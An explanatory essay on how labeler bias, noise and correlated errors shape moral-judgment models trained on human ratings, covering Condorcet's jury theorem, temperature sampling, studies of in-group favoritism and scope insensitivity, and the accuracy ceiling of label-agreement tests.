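In the seaside town, ratings of queue-jumping tourists average 6 with a variance of 3. We assume the correct rating is 4, which makes the shared bias 2. We also assume that labeler-specific bias contributes 2 of the 3 units of variance and noise contributes 1.

| Labelers | Shared bias | Labeler-specific bias | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
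| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4.03 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 4.003 |

The first nine additional labelers reduce the error by 2.7, and the next 990 reduce it by less than 0.3. Meanwhile, the average looks increasingly trustworthy. With 100 labelers, its standard error is 0.17 and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5.7 to 6.3, far from the correct rating of 4. The interval measures how close the average is to the whole pool's average rating, so a developer who reads it as a margin of error around the correct rating will become more confident in a wrong rating as labels are added.

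Asking new people reduces error more than asking the same people again. If each of n labelers rates the case m times, the noise term falls to σ_e²/(nm), but the labeler-specific term stays at σ_d²/n. In this example, the expected squared error is 6.01 with a hundred ratings from one labeler, 4.21 with ten ratings from each of ten labelers, and 4.03 with one rating from each of a hundred labelers.

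Psychometricians have names for common labeler-specific biases. Severe raters score everything low, lenient raters score everything high, and central raters avoid both ends of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, looked for these biases in an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. They found three consistently lenient raters and three mostly severe ones, one of whom also tended to stay near the middle of the scale. Many of the summaries had scores from only one rater, so no other rater's scores could offset that rater's bias.

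The statistical model estimates each rater's severity and subtracts it. The log-odds that a summary receives a given score rather than the next lower one equal the summary's quality, minus the criterion's difficulty, minus the rater's severity, minus a threshold that describes how the rater uses the scale. Raters must score some of the same summaries, because otherwise a harsh rater can't be distinguished from a bad batch of summaries.

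The model also measures each rater's severity only relative to that of the other raters. Lowering every rater's severity and every summary's quality by one unit leaves all the predicted log-odds unchanged, so the estimates would not show whether all 15 raters were too lenient.

### Correlated errors

Statisticians often describe shared error as a correlation. Let each labeler's error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two labelers have correlation r. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University work out the case of two variables, whose average has variance σ²(1 + r)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance only if r is zero. For n labelers, the variance of the summed errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives

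Var(average error) = σ² [r + (1 − r)/n]

If each labeler's error has a standard deviation of 2 and any two labelers' errors have a correlation of 0.25, averaging ten labelers brings the variance down from 4 to 1.3 and the standard deviation to 1.14. Averaging a hundred brings the standard deviation to 1.01, and no number of labelers brings it below 1. If the errors were independent, four labelers would bring the standard deviation to 1, ten to 0.63, and a hundred to 0.2.

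The floor of rσ² comes from the shared bias, b(x). Across many cases, the errors of two labelers vary together only because both contain b(x). If b(x) averages to zero over the cases, the covariance of the errors is the average of b(x)². That average is 1 in this example, as it would be if b(x) were +2 in an eighth of the cases, −2 in another eighth, and zero in the rest. The average of a very large pool of labelers would then be right in three quarters of the cases and off by two points in the others, which gives its error a standard deviation of 1 across all the cases.

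The correlation between labelers' errors can leave out part of their bias. If labelers rate every case one point too harshly, their errors have a mean of one. A correlation does not depend on means, so the squared offset must be added to the floor separately. A developer also cannot estimate r by correlating two labelers' ratings. Both labelers will rate an assault as worse than a late arrival because it is worse, so their ratings will correlate even if their errors do not. To estimate the correlation of the errors, the developer needs the correct ratings.

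Errors can correlate among labelers who have never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that affect many voters at once even when the ballot is secret, including shared evidence, a shared language and conditions such as noise or heat. Labelers of moral cases share at least the text of each case. If the laptop case says the manager "snooped through" the messages instead of "read" them, every labeler sees the harsher verb.

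### Majority verdicts

For yes-or-no verdicts, developers usually combine the labels by majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result about such votes in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote independently, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority is then more likely to be right the more voters there are, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

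To see why, add two voters to an odd-sized group. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote, so imagine that all the votes but the last are tied. That last vote is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the two newcomers then overturn it with probability p². It is right with probability p, and the newcomers overturn it with probability (1 − p)². The net gain is

(1 − p)p² − p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

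Suppose an odd number of labelers judge independently, each with probability p of being right. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if p is above one half, adding two more labelers makes the majority more likely to be right. If a shared bias pushes p below one half, each additional pair makes the majority less likely to be right.

| Labelers | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
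|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If each labeler is right 60 percent of the time, a bias that changes one in five of their verdicts from correct to incorrect lowers their accuracy to 40 percent. With 101 labelers, the majority verdict then goes from almost always right to almost always wrong.

Labeler-specific bias cancels in a vote much as noise does. If 60 percent of a large pool of labelers would always answer a question correctly and 40 percent never would, the majority vote of 101 labelers drawn at random would be correct 98 percent of the time.

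Condorcet's two premises, that votes are independent and that each labeler's accuracy p exceeds one half, are hard to satisfy together. If p is accuracy over all cases, it may well exceed one half, but the votes are correlated because many labelers get the same misleading cases wrong. If p is accuracy on a single case, the votes are closer to independent, but p will be below one half on some cases.

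In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), half of the problems are easy, and each voter gets them right 99 percent of the time. The other half are difficult, and each voter gets them right 49 percent of the time. Each voter is therefore right 74 percent of the time overall. The majority of a very large group is right about nearly every easy problem and wrong about nearly every difficult one, so it is right only about half of the time, less often than any of its members. Accuracy declines slowly as the group grows because 49 percent is close to one half. By the same arithmetic, the majority would be right about 71 percent of the time in a group of 101 and about 51 percent of the time in a group of 10,001.

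Larger groups do better if voters' accuracy is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. The example violates this condition, since there are problems with 49 percent accuracy and none with 51 percent. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that, even when the condition holds, the majority's accuracy approaches a limit as the group grows: the share of problems on which voters are right more than half of the time, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half of the time. This limit is not generally 100 percent. If voters are right more than half of the time on 80 percent of problems and less than half of the time on the rest, it is 80 percent. The same limit applies to a model that predicts its labelers perfectly and gives their most common answer.

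### Noise in the predicted probabilities

A model trained on individual verdicts converges on their probabilities, and noise does not cancel there. On a yes-or-no question, a slip can only turn the answer that a labeler meant into the other one. Let s be the probability that an attentive labeler says "wrong", and let a fraction ρ of all verdicts be random clicks. The probability of a "wrong" label is then

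q = (1 − ρ)s + ρ/2

If a fraction ρ of the verdicts are random clicks and attentive labelers say "wrong" with probability s, the model converges on a probability q of "wrong" that satisfies q − ½ = (1 − ρ)(s − ½). Random clicks therefore move the probability toward one half but never past it. If every attentive labeler would say "wrong" and a fifth of the verdicts are random, the model converges on 0.90. More labels make that estimate more precise but don't move it toward 1. A chatbot that samples its answers will still output "acceptable" one time in ten, while always choosing the more probable answer removes the noise completely.

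Zhang and colleagues use the same formula, allowing any number of possible answers, to describe an expert who answers at random with probability ρ and correctly otherwise. They prove that a model trained on this expert's answers outperforms the expert if it favors the most probable answer strongly enough when sampling.

Developers control this concentration with a setting called temperature. Software usually raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A 70/30 split stays the same at temperature 1 but becomes about 84/16 at 0.5 and 99/1 at 0.2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer. The same happens when the split comes from a bias the labelers share, so taking the top answer can also enlarge a bias.

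Errors from careless labeling don't always cancel. If 55 percent of attentive labelers say "wrong", but a fifth of all verdicts come from people who just click the first button, "acceptable", the share of "wrong" falls to 44 percent and the top answer changes. Rating scales have a similar problem near their ends. A random click on a scale from 0 to 10 averages 5, so if attentive labelers all give a 9 and one rating in five is a random click, the mean settles at 8.2. Adding more labelers won't raise it, because random clicks consistently pull the mean toward the middle of the scale, which makes their effect part of b(x). The median in this example stays at 9.

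### One label per case

Datasets with a single verdict per description leave nothing to average within a case, but a model can average across cases. If it gives the same prediction to m similar cases, each with one rating from a different labeler, the squared-error loss is lowest when that prediction is the mean of the m ratings. Its expected squared error on a particular case x from the group is

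(b̄ + c̄ − c(x))² + (σ_d² + σ_e²)/m

Here b̄ and c̄ are the shared bias and the correct rating, averaged over the group. The labeler-specific bias and the noise shrink as m grows, just as they shrank with n when many people rated one case. But the model now has a new error, c̄ − c(x), because it treats cases as the same when they may differ in how wrong they are.

Averaging across cases can also reduce errors that adding labelers would not. If a misprint in one description makes a kept promise look like a broken one, everyone who reads it will make the same mistake, so more ratings of that description would not help. But the misprint affects only one of the m cases, so the error it causes adds only 1/m of its size to b̄. A bias that depends on a feature shared by all the cases in the group remains in b̄ at full size.

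For example, suppose 400 people each rate a different story about queue-jumping, 200 with tourists and 200 with neighbors. If the ratings average 6 for tourists and 4 for neighbors, with a variance of 3 in both groups, the estimated gap of 2 has a standard error of 0.17. A model that can tell tourists from neighbors has ample evidence for the gap, even though nobody rated both kinds of story.

Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of averaging in a simulation. Five artificial experts sorted inputs into ten categories, each using its own distorted copy of the correct sorting rule. The researchers then trained a simple model on 10,000 examples, each labeled by one randomly chosen expert. When the experts' distortions were large enough and the temperature was low, the model was more accurate than the best expert. Each expert's distortion stayed the same throughout, so biases specific to individual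 labelers had canceled even though each example had only one label.

### Outperforming the labelers

When all labelers label every case equally often, answers sampled from the model at temperature 1 score the same as the average labeler, so they cannot beat the best one.

The most common answer differs from an average, and its accuracy depends on how the labelers' errors overlap. For example, three labelers might answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time.

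| The labelers' errors | Sampled answers right | Top answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Each errs at random, on any case | 70% | 100% |
| Each always errs on the same cases, which are unrelated to the others' | 70% | 79% |
| Each always errs on the same cases, which overlap as much as possible | 70% | 70% |

In the first row, the correct answer has a probability of 0.7 on every case, so it is always the top answer. In the second row, the top answer is right whenever at least two of the three labelers are right. This happens slightly less often than the best labeler is right, though the top answer would be right much more often with more labelers who were equally good. In the third row, the other two labelers also get wrong every case that the best labeler gets wrong, and taking the top answer is no more accurate than sampling.

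Zhang and colleagues tested their theory in chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained models called ChessFormer to predict the next character in game records from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass the players they learned from.

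Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues explain that weak players may play reasonably well until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, no single blunder is common enough to become the model's top move.

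The third model failed to exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. They point out that moves vary less in the datasets with higher rating limits. This evidence is limited because it comes from three datasets and covers only positions that occur often, which excludes most of the middle game. A fairly small model playing without a board may also be unable to get far beyond 1500, since the two successful models stopped near there as well. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the failure resembles the third row of the table, because when most 1500-rated players miss the same tactic, choosing the most common move does not remove the error.

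### Specialists and shared misconceptions

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares three authors with the chess paper, controls exactly what each expert knows. The researchers took a network of facts about people and places from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that a model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs of simple statements about this network. Each expert had a fixed chance of knowing any given fact and otherwise believed a false version, such as the wrong country for a person's birthplace. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 10 million of these paragraphs and had it complete the statements.

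With 100 experts who each knew 20 percent of the facts, more than 80 percent of the model's top answers were correct. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20 percent.

In the experiment, the right country could win with about 20 of the 100 experts' votes because the wrong answers were scattered over many countries. If the other 80 experts spread their answers over 40 countries, each wrong country got about two votes. Under Condorcet's theorem, a group of voters who are each right 20 percent of the time should almost always be wrong, but the theorem assumes only two options, so all the wrong votes go to the same one.

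Errors in moral verdicts often can't scatter across many different wrong answers. If the only options are "wrong" and "acceptable", everyone who errs gives the same answer, and the correct verdict needs more than half of the labels to win. A result based on open-ended factual questions therefore overstates how much labeler error pooling can tolerate in most moral datasets.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about a subject often share their misconceptions, in which case a majority vote may fail. They argue that a model can still outperform its sources if people write mostly about what they know. In a second experiment, they divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how closely the experts kept to their own. An expert who was right about a fraction s of an area mentioned each fact in it with probability

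αs + (1 − α)

Experts mention facts in proportion to how well they know the area when α = 1, and mention everything equally often when α = 0. Accuracy rose as α increased from 0.8 to 1, and with enough experts it came close to 100 percent, even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts.

By the same formula, the condition becomes strict when most labelers share a misconception. Suppose one labeler in twenty knows the correct verdict on a yes-or-no question and the other nineteen believe the opposite. At α = 0.9, each of the nineteen comments a tenth as often as the one who knows, but there are so many of them that only 34 percent of the labels are correct. At α = 0.98, 72 percent are correct. Half are correct when α is about 0.95.

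Abreu and colleagues don't appear to have tested a case where the uninformed agree on the same falsehood. As they describe the experiment, they generate each expert's false beliefs separately, with no step that creates such agreement. The experiment shows that a model can accumulate knowledge from many specialists, but it gives less support to the claim that specialists can outweigh a common misconception.

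They also prove a condition for two experts, a and b, which applies when the model samples at temperature 1:

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here r_a(x) is expert a's expected score on case x, and g(a|x) is the probability that a label on that case comes from a. The model can beat both experts only if, on average, the better expert on a case also supplies more of its labels. For example, two experts might each be right 90 percent of the time on their own half of the cases and 50 percent on the other half, or 70 percent overall. If each supplies 90 percent of the labels in their own half, the model's sampled answers are right 86 percent of the time. That falls to 70 percent if they supply equal shares, and to 54 percent if each supplies 90 percent of the labels in the other's half.

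Developers of moral predictors usually can't assume that the condition holds. Labelers who choose their own tasks may prefer subjects they understand, but they may also prefer subjects that make them angry. The former waiters who label mostly restaurant cases know the work better than other labelers, and they rate rudeness to staff two points higher. Their extra influence moves the model closer to the correct ratings if the higher ratings are correct and further away if the extra two points are a bias, but the labels would be the same in either case.

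## How in-group favoritism and scope insensitivity enter the learned function

The shared bias b(x) depends on the case, so a model can predict it from the case's description. In-group favoritism depends on who is involved, which the description often reveals. Scope insensitivity produces an error that varies with the number of people involved. If ratings barely rise as the number of victims grows, they fall further below the correct rating.

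### A bias as a predictive feature

Suppose a model computes its severity rating as a weighted sum of features of the description, f(x) = Σₖ wₖφₖ(x). One feature might equal 1 if somebody breaks a bone and 0 otherwise, and another might equal 1 if the victim is a foreigner. Under squared error, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the weight wₖ is

−2 E[(r − f(x)) φₖ(x)]

At the minimum, this slope is zero for every feature. So for a yes-or-no feature, the average prediction equals the labelers' average rating across all the cases that have the feature.

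If labelers rate harms to foreigners 0.9 points lower than otherwise similar harms to compatriots, a model that ignores nationality predicts ratings that are too high for foreigners and too low for compatriots. Training reduces the loss by making the weight on "foreigner" negative. It sets the weight on "broken bone" by the same rule, without distinguishing features that ought to matter from features that ought not to.

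The incentive depends on how common the feature is. If half of the victims are foreigners, ignoring nationality adds 0.45², or about 0.20, to the expected squared error. If one victim in twenty is a foreigner, it adds about 0.04. A model may therefore learn a bias against a rarely mentioned group more slowly, although the function that minimizes the expected error still has the full bias.

Labelers judge the same description that the model receives. They can favor a compatriot only if a name, a place or some other detail identifies one, so any cue that triggers the bias is also available to the model. But the description doesn't show which group the labeler belongs to, so the model has to average across labelers, and the favoritism it learns depends on the makeup of the labeler pool.

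### How people judge insiders and outsiders

The best-known experiments on favoritism use minimal groups, which have a label but no history, conflict or shared interests. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) found that people placed in such groups favored their own when they distributed real rewards and penalties. The participants were 14 and 15 years old, according to FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, an open textbook chapter. Otten (2016) credits the design with directly inspiring two major theories of group behavior. The effect may depend on having a single rival group. *The minimal group paradigm* compared two groups with three and reported, as a preliminary result, no discrimination when there were three.

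In 2007, the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno directly tested how people judge conduct, rather than how they share out rewards. Participants could give themselves an easy task and leave a hard one to somebody else, or let chance decide. About 88 percent took the easy task without leaving it to chance, according to Northeastern University. They judged their own choice more mildly than the same choice by a stranger, but readily excused strangers who shared a trivial label with them.

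The original study had only 76 participants, but Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) repeated it online with 610 Americans in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* describes the procedure. Participants estimated the number of dots on a screen, and the researchers then randomly labeled them "overestimators" or "underestimators". The easy task was eight minutes of spotting differences between pictures, and the hard one was 20 minutes of logic problems. Participants generally thought members of the other group had assigned the tasks as fairly as members of their own, but those who identified strongly with their label, and only those, favored their own group.

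A second experiment used 606 Democrats and Republicans instead. They judged a nonpolitical task assignment less fair if a member of the other party had made it, and the strength of their party loyalty made no significant difference. This result is more relevant to moral predictors than the one with dots because descriptions of moral cases mention real groups.

These experiments varied who did the wrong, so they don't test favoritism toward victims. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* comes closer to testing it. Its second experiment used short stories about moral violations in which the people affected were described as liberals, conservatives or neither. Across two experiments with 958 participants in total, both liberals and conservatives endorsed moral values more strongly when the acts affected their own side.

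Bettache, Hamamura and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring Moral Virtue*, object that many of the transgressions studied also harm the judge's group, so harshness toward an outsider may partly be a reaction to that harm. They also report that people sometimes judge members of their own group more severely. Favoritism is therefore common but varies with the groups and the offense, so a single constant can only approximate it.

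### Favoritism in a mixed pool

As an approximation, suppose each labeler rates a harm 1.5 points less severe when the victim is outside their group. Suppose also that 80 percent of labelers belong to group A, 20 percent belong to group B, and all supply the same number of labels. For a harm to a member of A, only the fifth of labelers in B give the lower rating, so the average falls by 0.3 points. For a harm to a member of B, the four fifths in A do, so the average falls by 1.2 points. Group C has no labelers, so the average for a harm to one of its members falls by the full 1.5 points.

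If a share s of the labels comes from the victim's group and every other labeler takes δ points off the correct rating, a model trained with squared error learns a discount of δ(1 − s). The table applies this to a harm with a correct rating of 7.

| Victim's group | Pool of 80% A, 20% B | Pool of 50% A, 50% B | Equal thirds of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.7 | 6.25 | 6.0 |
| B | 5.8 | 6.25 | 6.0 |
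| C | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

Splitting the labelers evenly between groups A and B removes the gap of 0.9 between them, but group C still loses 1.5 points. Recruiting labelers from C closes that gap too.

Every rating in the last column is still one point too low, because two thirds of the labelers are outside any given victim's group. With ten equal groups, every rating would be 1.35 points too low. Adding groups makes the ratings more equal but lowers them overall. The lower ratings do no harm if the developer only compares cases. But if a moderation system acts on everything rated above 6.5, it will protect members of A when the labelers are 80 percent A and no one when they are split equally among the three groups.

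Calling 7 the correct rating assumes that labelers undervalue outsiders. If they instead overvalue their own group, the correct rating would be 5.5, and the first pool would add 1.2 points for A, 0.3 for B and nothing for C. The model's output and the gaps are the same either way. Robertson and colleagues found favoritism toward insiders in the dot groups and harshness toward outsiders in the political ones.

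Yes-or-no verdicts can make the gap much larger. Suppose labelers answer "wrong" whenever they would rate the harm at 6 or more. In the pool where 80 percent of labelers are from A, 80 percent then answer "wrong" for a victim from A, 20 percent for a victim from B, and none for a victim from C. A model that returns its most probable answer labels the act wrong when the victim is from A and acceptable when the victim is from B or C. Its verdicts match those of A's labelers in all three cases, whereas B's labelers still had a fifth of the influence on the average rating.

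### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The most cited evidence of scope insensitivity comes from a survey in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). In the survey, 1,205 people at two shopping malls in Georgia read about migratory waterfowl that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. The questionnaire asked how much they would be willing to pay for a rule requiring wire-net covers over the ponds. Each person read one of three versions, in which the covers would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year.

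| Deaths prevented per year | Answers analyzed | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The answers varied so widely that the $8 difference between the smallest and largest versions has a standard error of about $15. The data are compatible with an increase of up to about $37, nearly half, but even that would be a very small response to a hundredfold increase in the number of birds. The researchers discarded 29 percent of the answers, mainly because they contained no number or because the respondent objected to the exercise. They report that other ways of cleaning the data led to the same conclusions.

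Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. It expected damage claims based on surveys of this kind, so it had an interest in showing that such surveys were unreliable. William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test. Kevin Boyle, another member of the team, says that Exxon did not influence the choice of topics or how the researchers carried out the studies.

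A companion experiment concerned a national program to reduce the effects of oil spills. Respondents who named their own figure said they would pay more, on average, for a program covering only small spills than for one covering both small and large spills.

### Whether the answers measure values

Economists use this method, called contingent valuation, to price things that nobody buys, such as the survival of birds that respondents will never see. If the price doesn't depend on the number of birds, it is unclear what the respondents are valuing.

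Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed that people are stating what they would pay for the "moral satisfaction" of contributing to a good cause. Helping birds may feel equally satisfying whether there are 2,000 or 200,000 of them. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), Richard Carson replies that motives make little difference to an economist as long as the person would actually pay. He also blames poor surveys when the amounts people state don't rise with the size of the benefit. For example, if one group is asked to pay to protect a habitat for two endangered species and another to protect the same habitat for five, the first group may reason that all five species will benefit anyway, in which case both groups are valuing the same thing.

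Carson also questions an earlier example, in which Toronto residents would supposedly pay only slightly more to save the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small region. He estimates from Kahneman's original graph that they would have paid about 50 percent more. He counts over 30 tests that gave different versions of a survey to independent samples, and argues that good survey design can generally avoid scope insensitivity.

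A statistically significant increase in what people will pay may still be too small. Economic theory predicts that people will pay more for more of a good thing, but predicting how much more requires further assumptions. An expert panel convened by the US government listed "inadequate responsiveness" to scope among the faults that would make a survey unreliable. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) reviewed the published tests and found only three studies in which they could judge whether the response was large enough. In *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) replied that the critique had misinterpreted their study. The evidence that many surveys show some response to scope is therefore stronger than the evidence that the response is large enough.

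The form of the question also affects the answers. In the oil-spill experiment, 34 percent of respondents asked whether they would pay $1,000 said yes, but only 3 percent of those who named their own figure gave $1,000 or more. Both formats are unlikely to measure the same underlying value. *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach* offers a partial defense of the method. It uses ordinary economic theory to explain many of the apparent anomalies and notes that others also occur when people make real choices.

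A model trained on the waterfowl answers would learn a nearly constant price under either interpretation, but which one is right matters to anyone using its predictions. If Kahneman and Knetsch are right, the model predicts what people would pay to feel that they had helped, so dividing its prediction by the number of birds does not give the value of a bird. If Carson is right, a better questionnaire would have produced different labels.

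Like the people in the mall, moral labelers often see only one version of a case, without a larger or smaller one to compare it with. Boyle points out that shoppers in a real market can compare alternatives. He cites a study in which respondents who chose between options were more sensitive to scope than respondents in a parallel contingent-valuation survey. Datasets of single ratings may therefore contain more scope insensitivity than datasets of direct comparisons by the same labelers.

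### Adding and trading severity scores

To see what a model does with such labels, suppose the average severity rating for an accident with N victims is

s(N) = 5 + 0.5 log₁₀ N

Each tenfold increase in the number of victims adds half a point, so one victim scores 5.0, ten score 5.5, a hundred score 6.0 and a thousand score 6.5. A model that learns this curve will correctly rank accidents of the same kind by number of victims, so a test that checks only the ranking will not detect the scope insensitivity.

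If a developer adds the scores, two single-victim accidents have a combined score of 10. A single accident would need ten billion victims, more than the world's population, to reach that score. A planner that minimizes total severity would therefore accept one accident that injured everyone on Earth to prevent two accidents with one victim each.

Expected scores have a similar problem. A plan that is certain to injure ten people scores 5.5. A gamble with an 80 percent chance of injuring a thousand people, and a score of zero if nobody is injured, has an expected score of 0.8 × 6.5 = 5.2. The gamble looks better even though it injures 80 times as many people on average.

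Because the curve is flat, a modest difference in rating from any other source is also equivalent to a large difference in the number of victims. To offset a difference of g points, the number of victims must change by a factor of 10^(g/0.5). If the discounts from the mixed pool apply at every number of victims, the 0.9-point gap between groups A and B corresponds to a factor of about 63, so the model gives the same rating to injuring one member of A as to injuring 63 members of B. For group C, which has no labelers, the factor is about 250. These ratios can arise even if no labeler endorsed them, because they result from combining a moderate bias about groups with a weak response to numbers.

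### The limits of a rating scale

A labeler who thinks injuring a thousand people is a hundred times as bad as injuring ten can't express this on a scale that stops at 10. She has to compress her ratings for large numbers, so the curve may come from the scale rather than from her values.

This objection is correct about the ratings alone. If she rates an accident with one victim 5, reserves 10 for one that injures ten billion people, and adds half a point for each tenfold increase in victims, her ratings will follow exactly the curve above. Seismologists use the same kind of scale for earthquake magnitudes. Her ratings would contain no error, and the developer would be mistaken to add them up.

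Responses to the waterfowl survey stayed flat even though respondents could name any sum. At least half named $25 or less in every version. Limited budgets explain why the mean didn't rise from $80 to $8,000, but not why the median didn't rise to $50. The limits of a rating scale therefore can't be the only source of scope insensitivity. Still, paying to protect birds differs from judging injuries to people, and the survey doesn't show how much of the flatness in a particular set of moral ratings comes from the scale.

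A developer could check whether the labelers' judgments are insensitive to scope, or only their ratings, by asking them how many accidents with ten victims would be as bad as one with a thousand. A labeler who answers "a hundred" has only compressed her ratings, while one who answers "two" is insensitive to scope in her judgment as well. The ratings alone are compatible with both explanations, and a model trained on them will learn the same curve in either case.

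### Which biases a more diverse pool can remove

Let bᵢ(x) be labeler i's total bias on case x, including the part that others share, and let wᵢ again be that labeler's share of the labels. A squared-error model learns the weighted average bias Σᵢ wᵢbᵢ(x), which lies between the smallest and largest individual biases. If every available labeler errs in the same direction, changing their shares cannot bring the average to zero.

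The same rule applies to the gap between two groups of victims. Labelers from A rate harms to A 1.5 points above harms to B, and labelers from B do the reverse, so an even mixture cancels the gap. Labelers from A also rate harms to A 1.5 points above harms to C, but labelers from B rate the two equally because both groups are outsiders to them. An even mixture of A and B labelers therefore still has a gap of 0.75 points between A and C. Only labelers from C have a gap in the opposite direction that could offset it. Animals, infants and future generations can't supply labelers, so if all adults give harms to them less weight, that lower weight will remain in any pool of labelers.

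Labelers who judge their own group more harshly, such as those Bettache and colleagues describe, would offset some of the favoritism. If 70 percent of labelers rate an outsider's offense one point too severely and the other 30 percent rate an insider's offense one point too severely, the average gap is 0.4 points. It would be 1 point if every labeler favored insiders.

Scope insensitivity is harder to offset this way because it usually biases everyone in the same direction. Suppose the chosen standard adds 1.5 points for each tenfold increase in victims, while individual labelers add between 0.3 and 0.7. Any mixture of these labelers will also add between 0.3 and 0.7. Recruiting from more countries could remove most of the gaps in how the ratings treat those countries' citizens and still leave the response to victim numbers almost unchanged, unless some of the new labelers react to numbers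 much more strongly.

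## How to compute the accuracy ceiling

A model that predicts its labelers perfectly still disagrees with many of them, because they disagree with one another. This limits how often the model's verdicts can match the labels, and a developer can estimate that limit from the labels. The model also gives an incorrect verdict wherever most labelers do. The accuracy ceiling is the highest share of correct verdicts that a perfect predictor of the labelers can reach. To estimate it, the developer also needs correct verdicts for at least a sample of the cases.

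### A test with 1,000 cases

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no cases. On 800 of them, 80 percent of labelers give the correct verdict. On the other 200, a shared bias leads 70 percent of labelers to give the wrong verdict. The table compares three ways of answering.

| Who answers | Correct verdicts | Agreement with a randomly drawn labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Another randomly drawn labeler | 70% | 66% |
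| A perfect predictor that gives the plurality verdict | 80% | 78% |
| A model that is always right | 100% | 70% |

The perfect predictor agrees with 80 percent of labelers on the 800 cases and 70 percent on the other 200, so its label agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.78. The model that is always right agrees with only 30 percent of labelers on the 200 biased cases, so its label agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. A test of label agreement therefore scores the model that is always right eight points below the perfect predictor, which is wrong on 200 of the 1,000 cases.

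Random variation in the sampled labels would hardly ever change this order. The two models give the same answers on the 800 cases, so their scores can differ only on the other 200. With one label per case, the biased model matches about 140 of those 200 labels and the correct model about 60. The difference of 80 has a standard deviation of only 13.

Collecting more labels for each test case and scoring against the majority verdict makes the correct model's disadvantage larger.

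| Labels per test case | Score of the biased predictor | Score of the correct model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 70% |
| 5 | 92.1% | 78.6% |
| 15 | 98.7% | 80.7% |
| 101 | 100% | 80% |

The last column is also the share of test labels that are correct, since a model that is always right matches a label exactly when the label is right. The share is slightly above 80 percent with 15 labels because the majority is still right by chance in one biased case in twenty. This almost never happens with 101 labels.

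Models between these extremes are hard to tell apart by label agreement. Suppose one model follows the plurality verdict except on 100 of the biased cases, which it answers correctly, and another follows it except on 67 of the unbiased cases, where it makes ordinary mistakes. Both match individual labelers 74 percent of the time, but the first is right on 90 percent of cases and the second on 73 percent.

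*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3 percent of the labels are wrong across ten machine-learning test sets. Larger models matched the faulty labels better than smaller models did, but they did worse on the same examples when scored against corrected labels. The correction did not change the models' overall ranking, probably because so few labels were wrong. The ranking would be more likely to change on a moral dataset whose labelers shared a bias on a fifth of the cases.

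### Estimating the best possible label agreement

The lowest error rate that any predictor can achieve on a given distribution of labels is the Bayes error. If a share p of labelers call an act "wrong", the better of the two answers still disagrees with the smaller of p and 1 − p. Averaging over cases gives

Bayes error = E[min(p, 1 − p)]

The best possible label agreement on yes-or-no cases is 1 minus the Bayes error. In the 1,000-case test, the Bayes error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.22.

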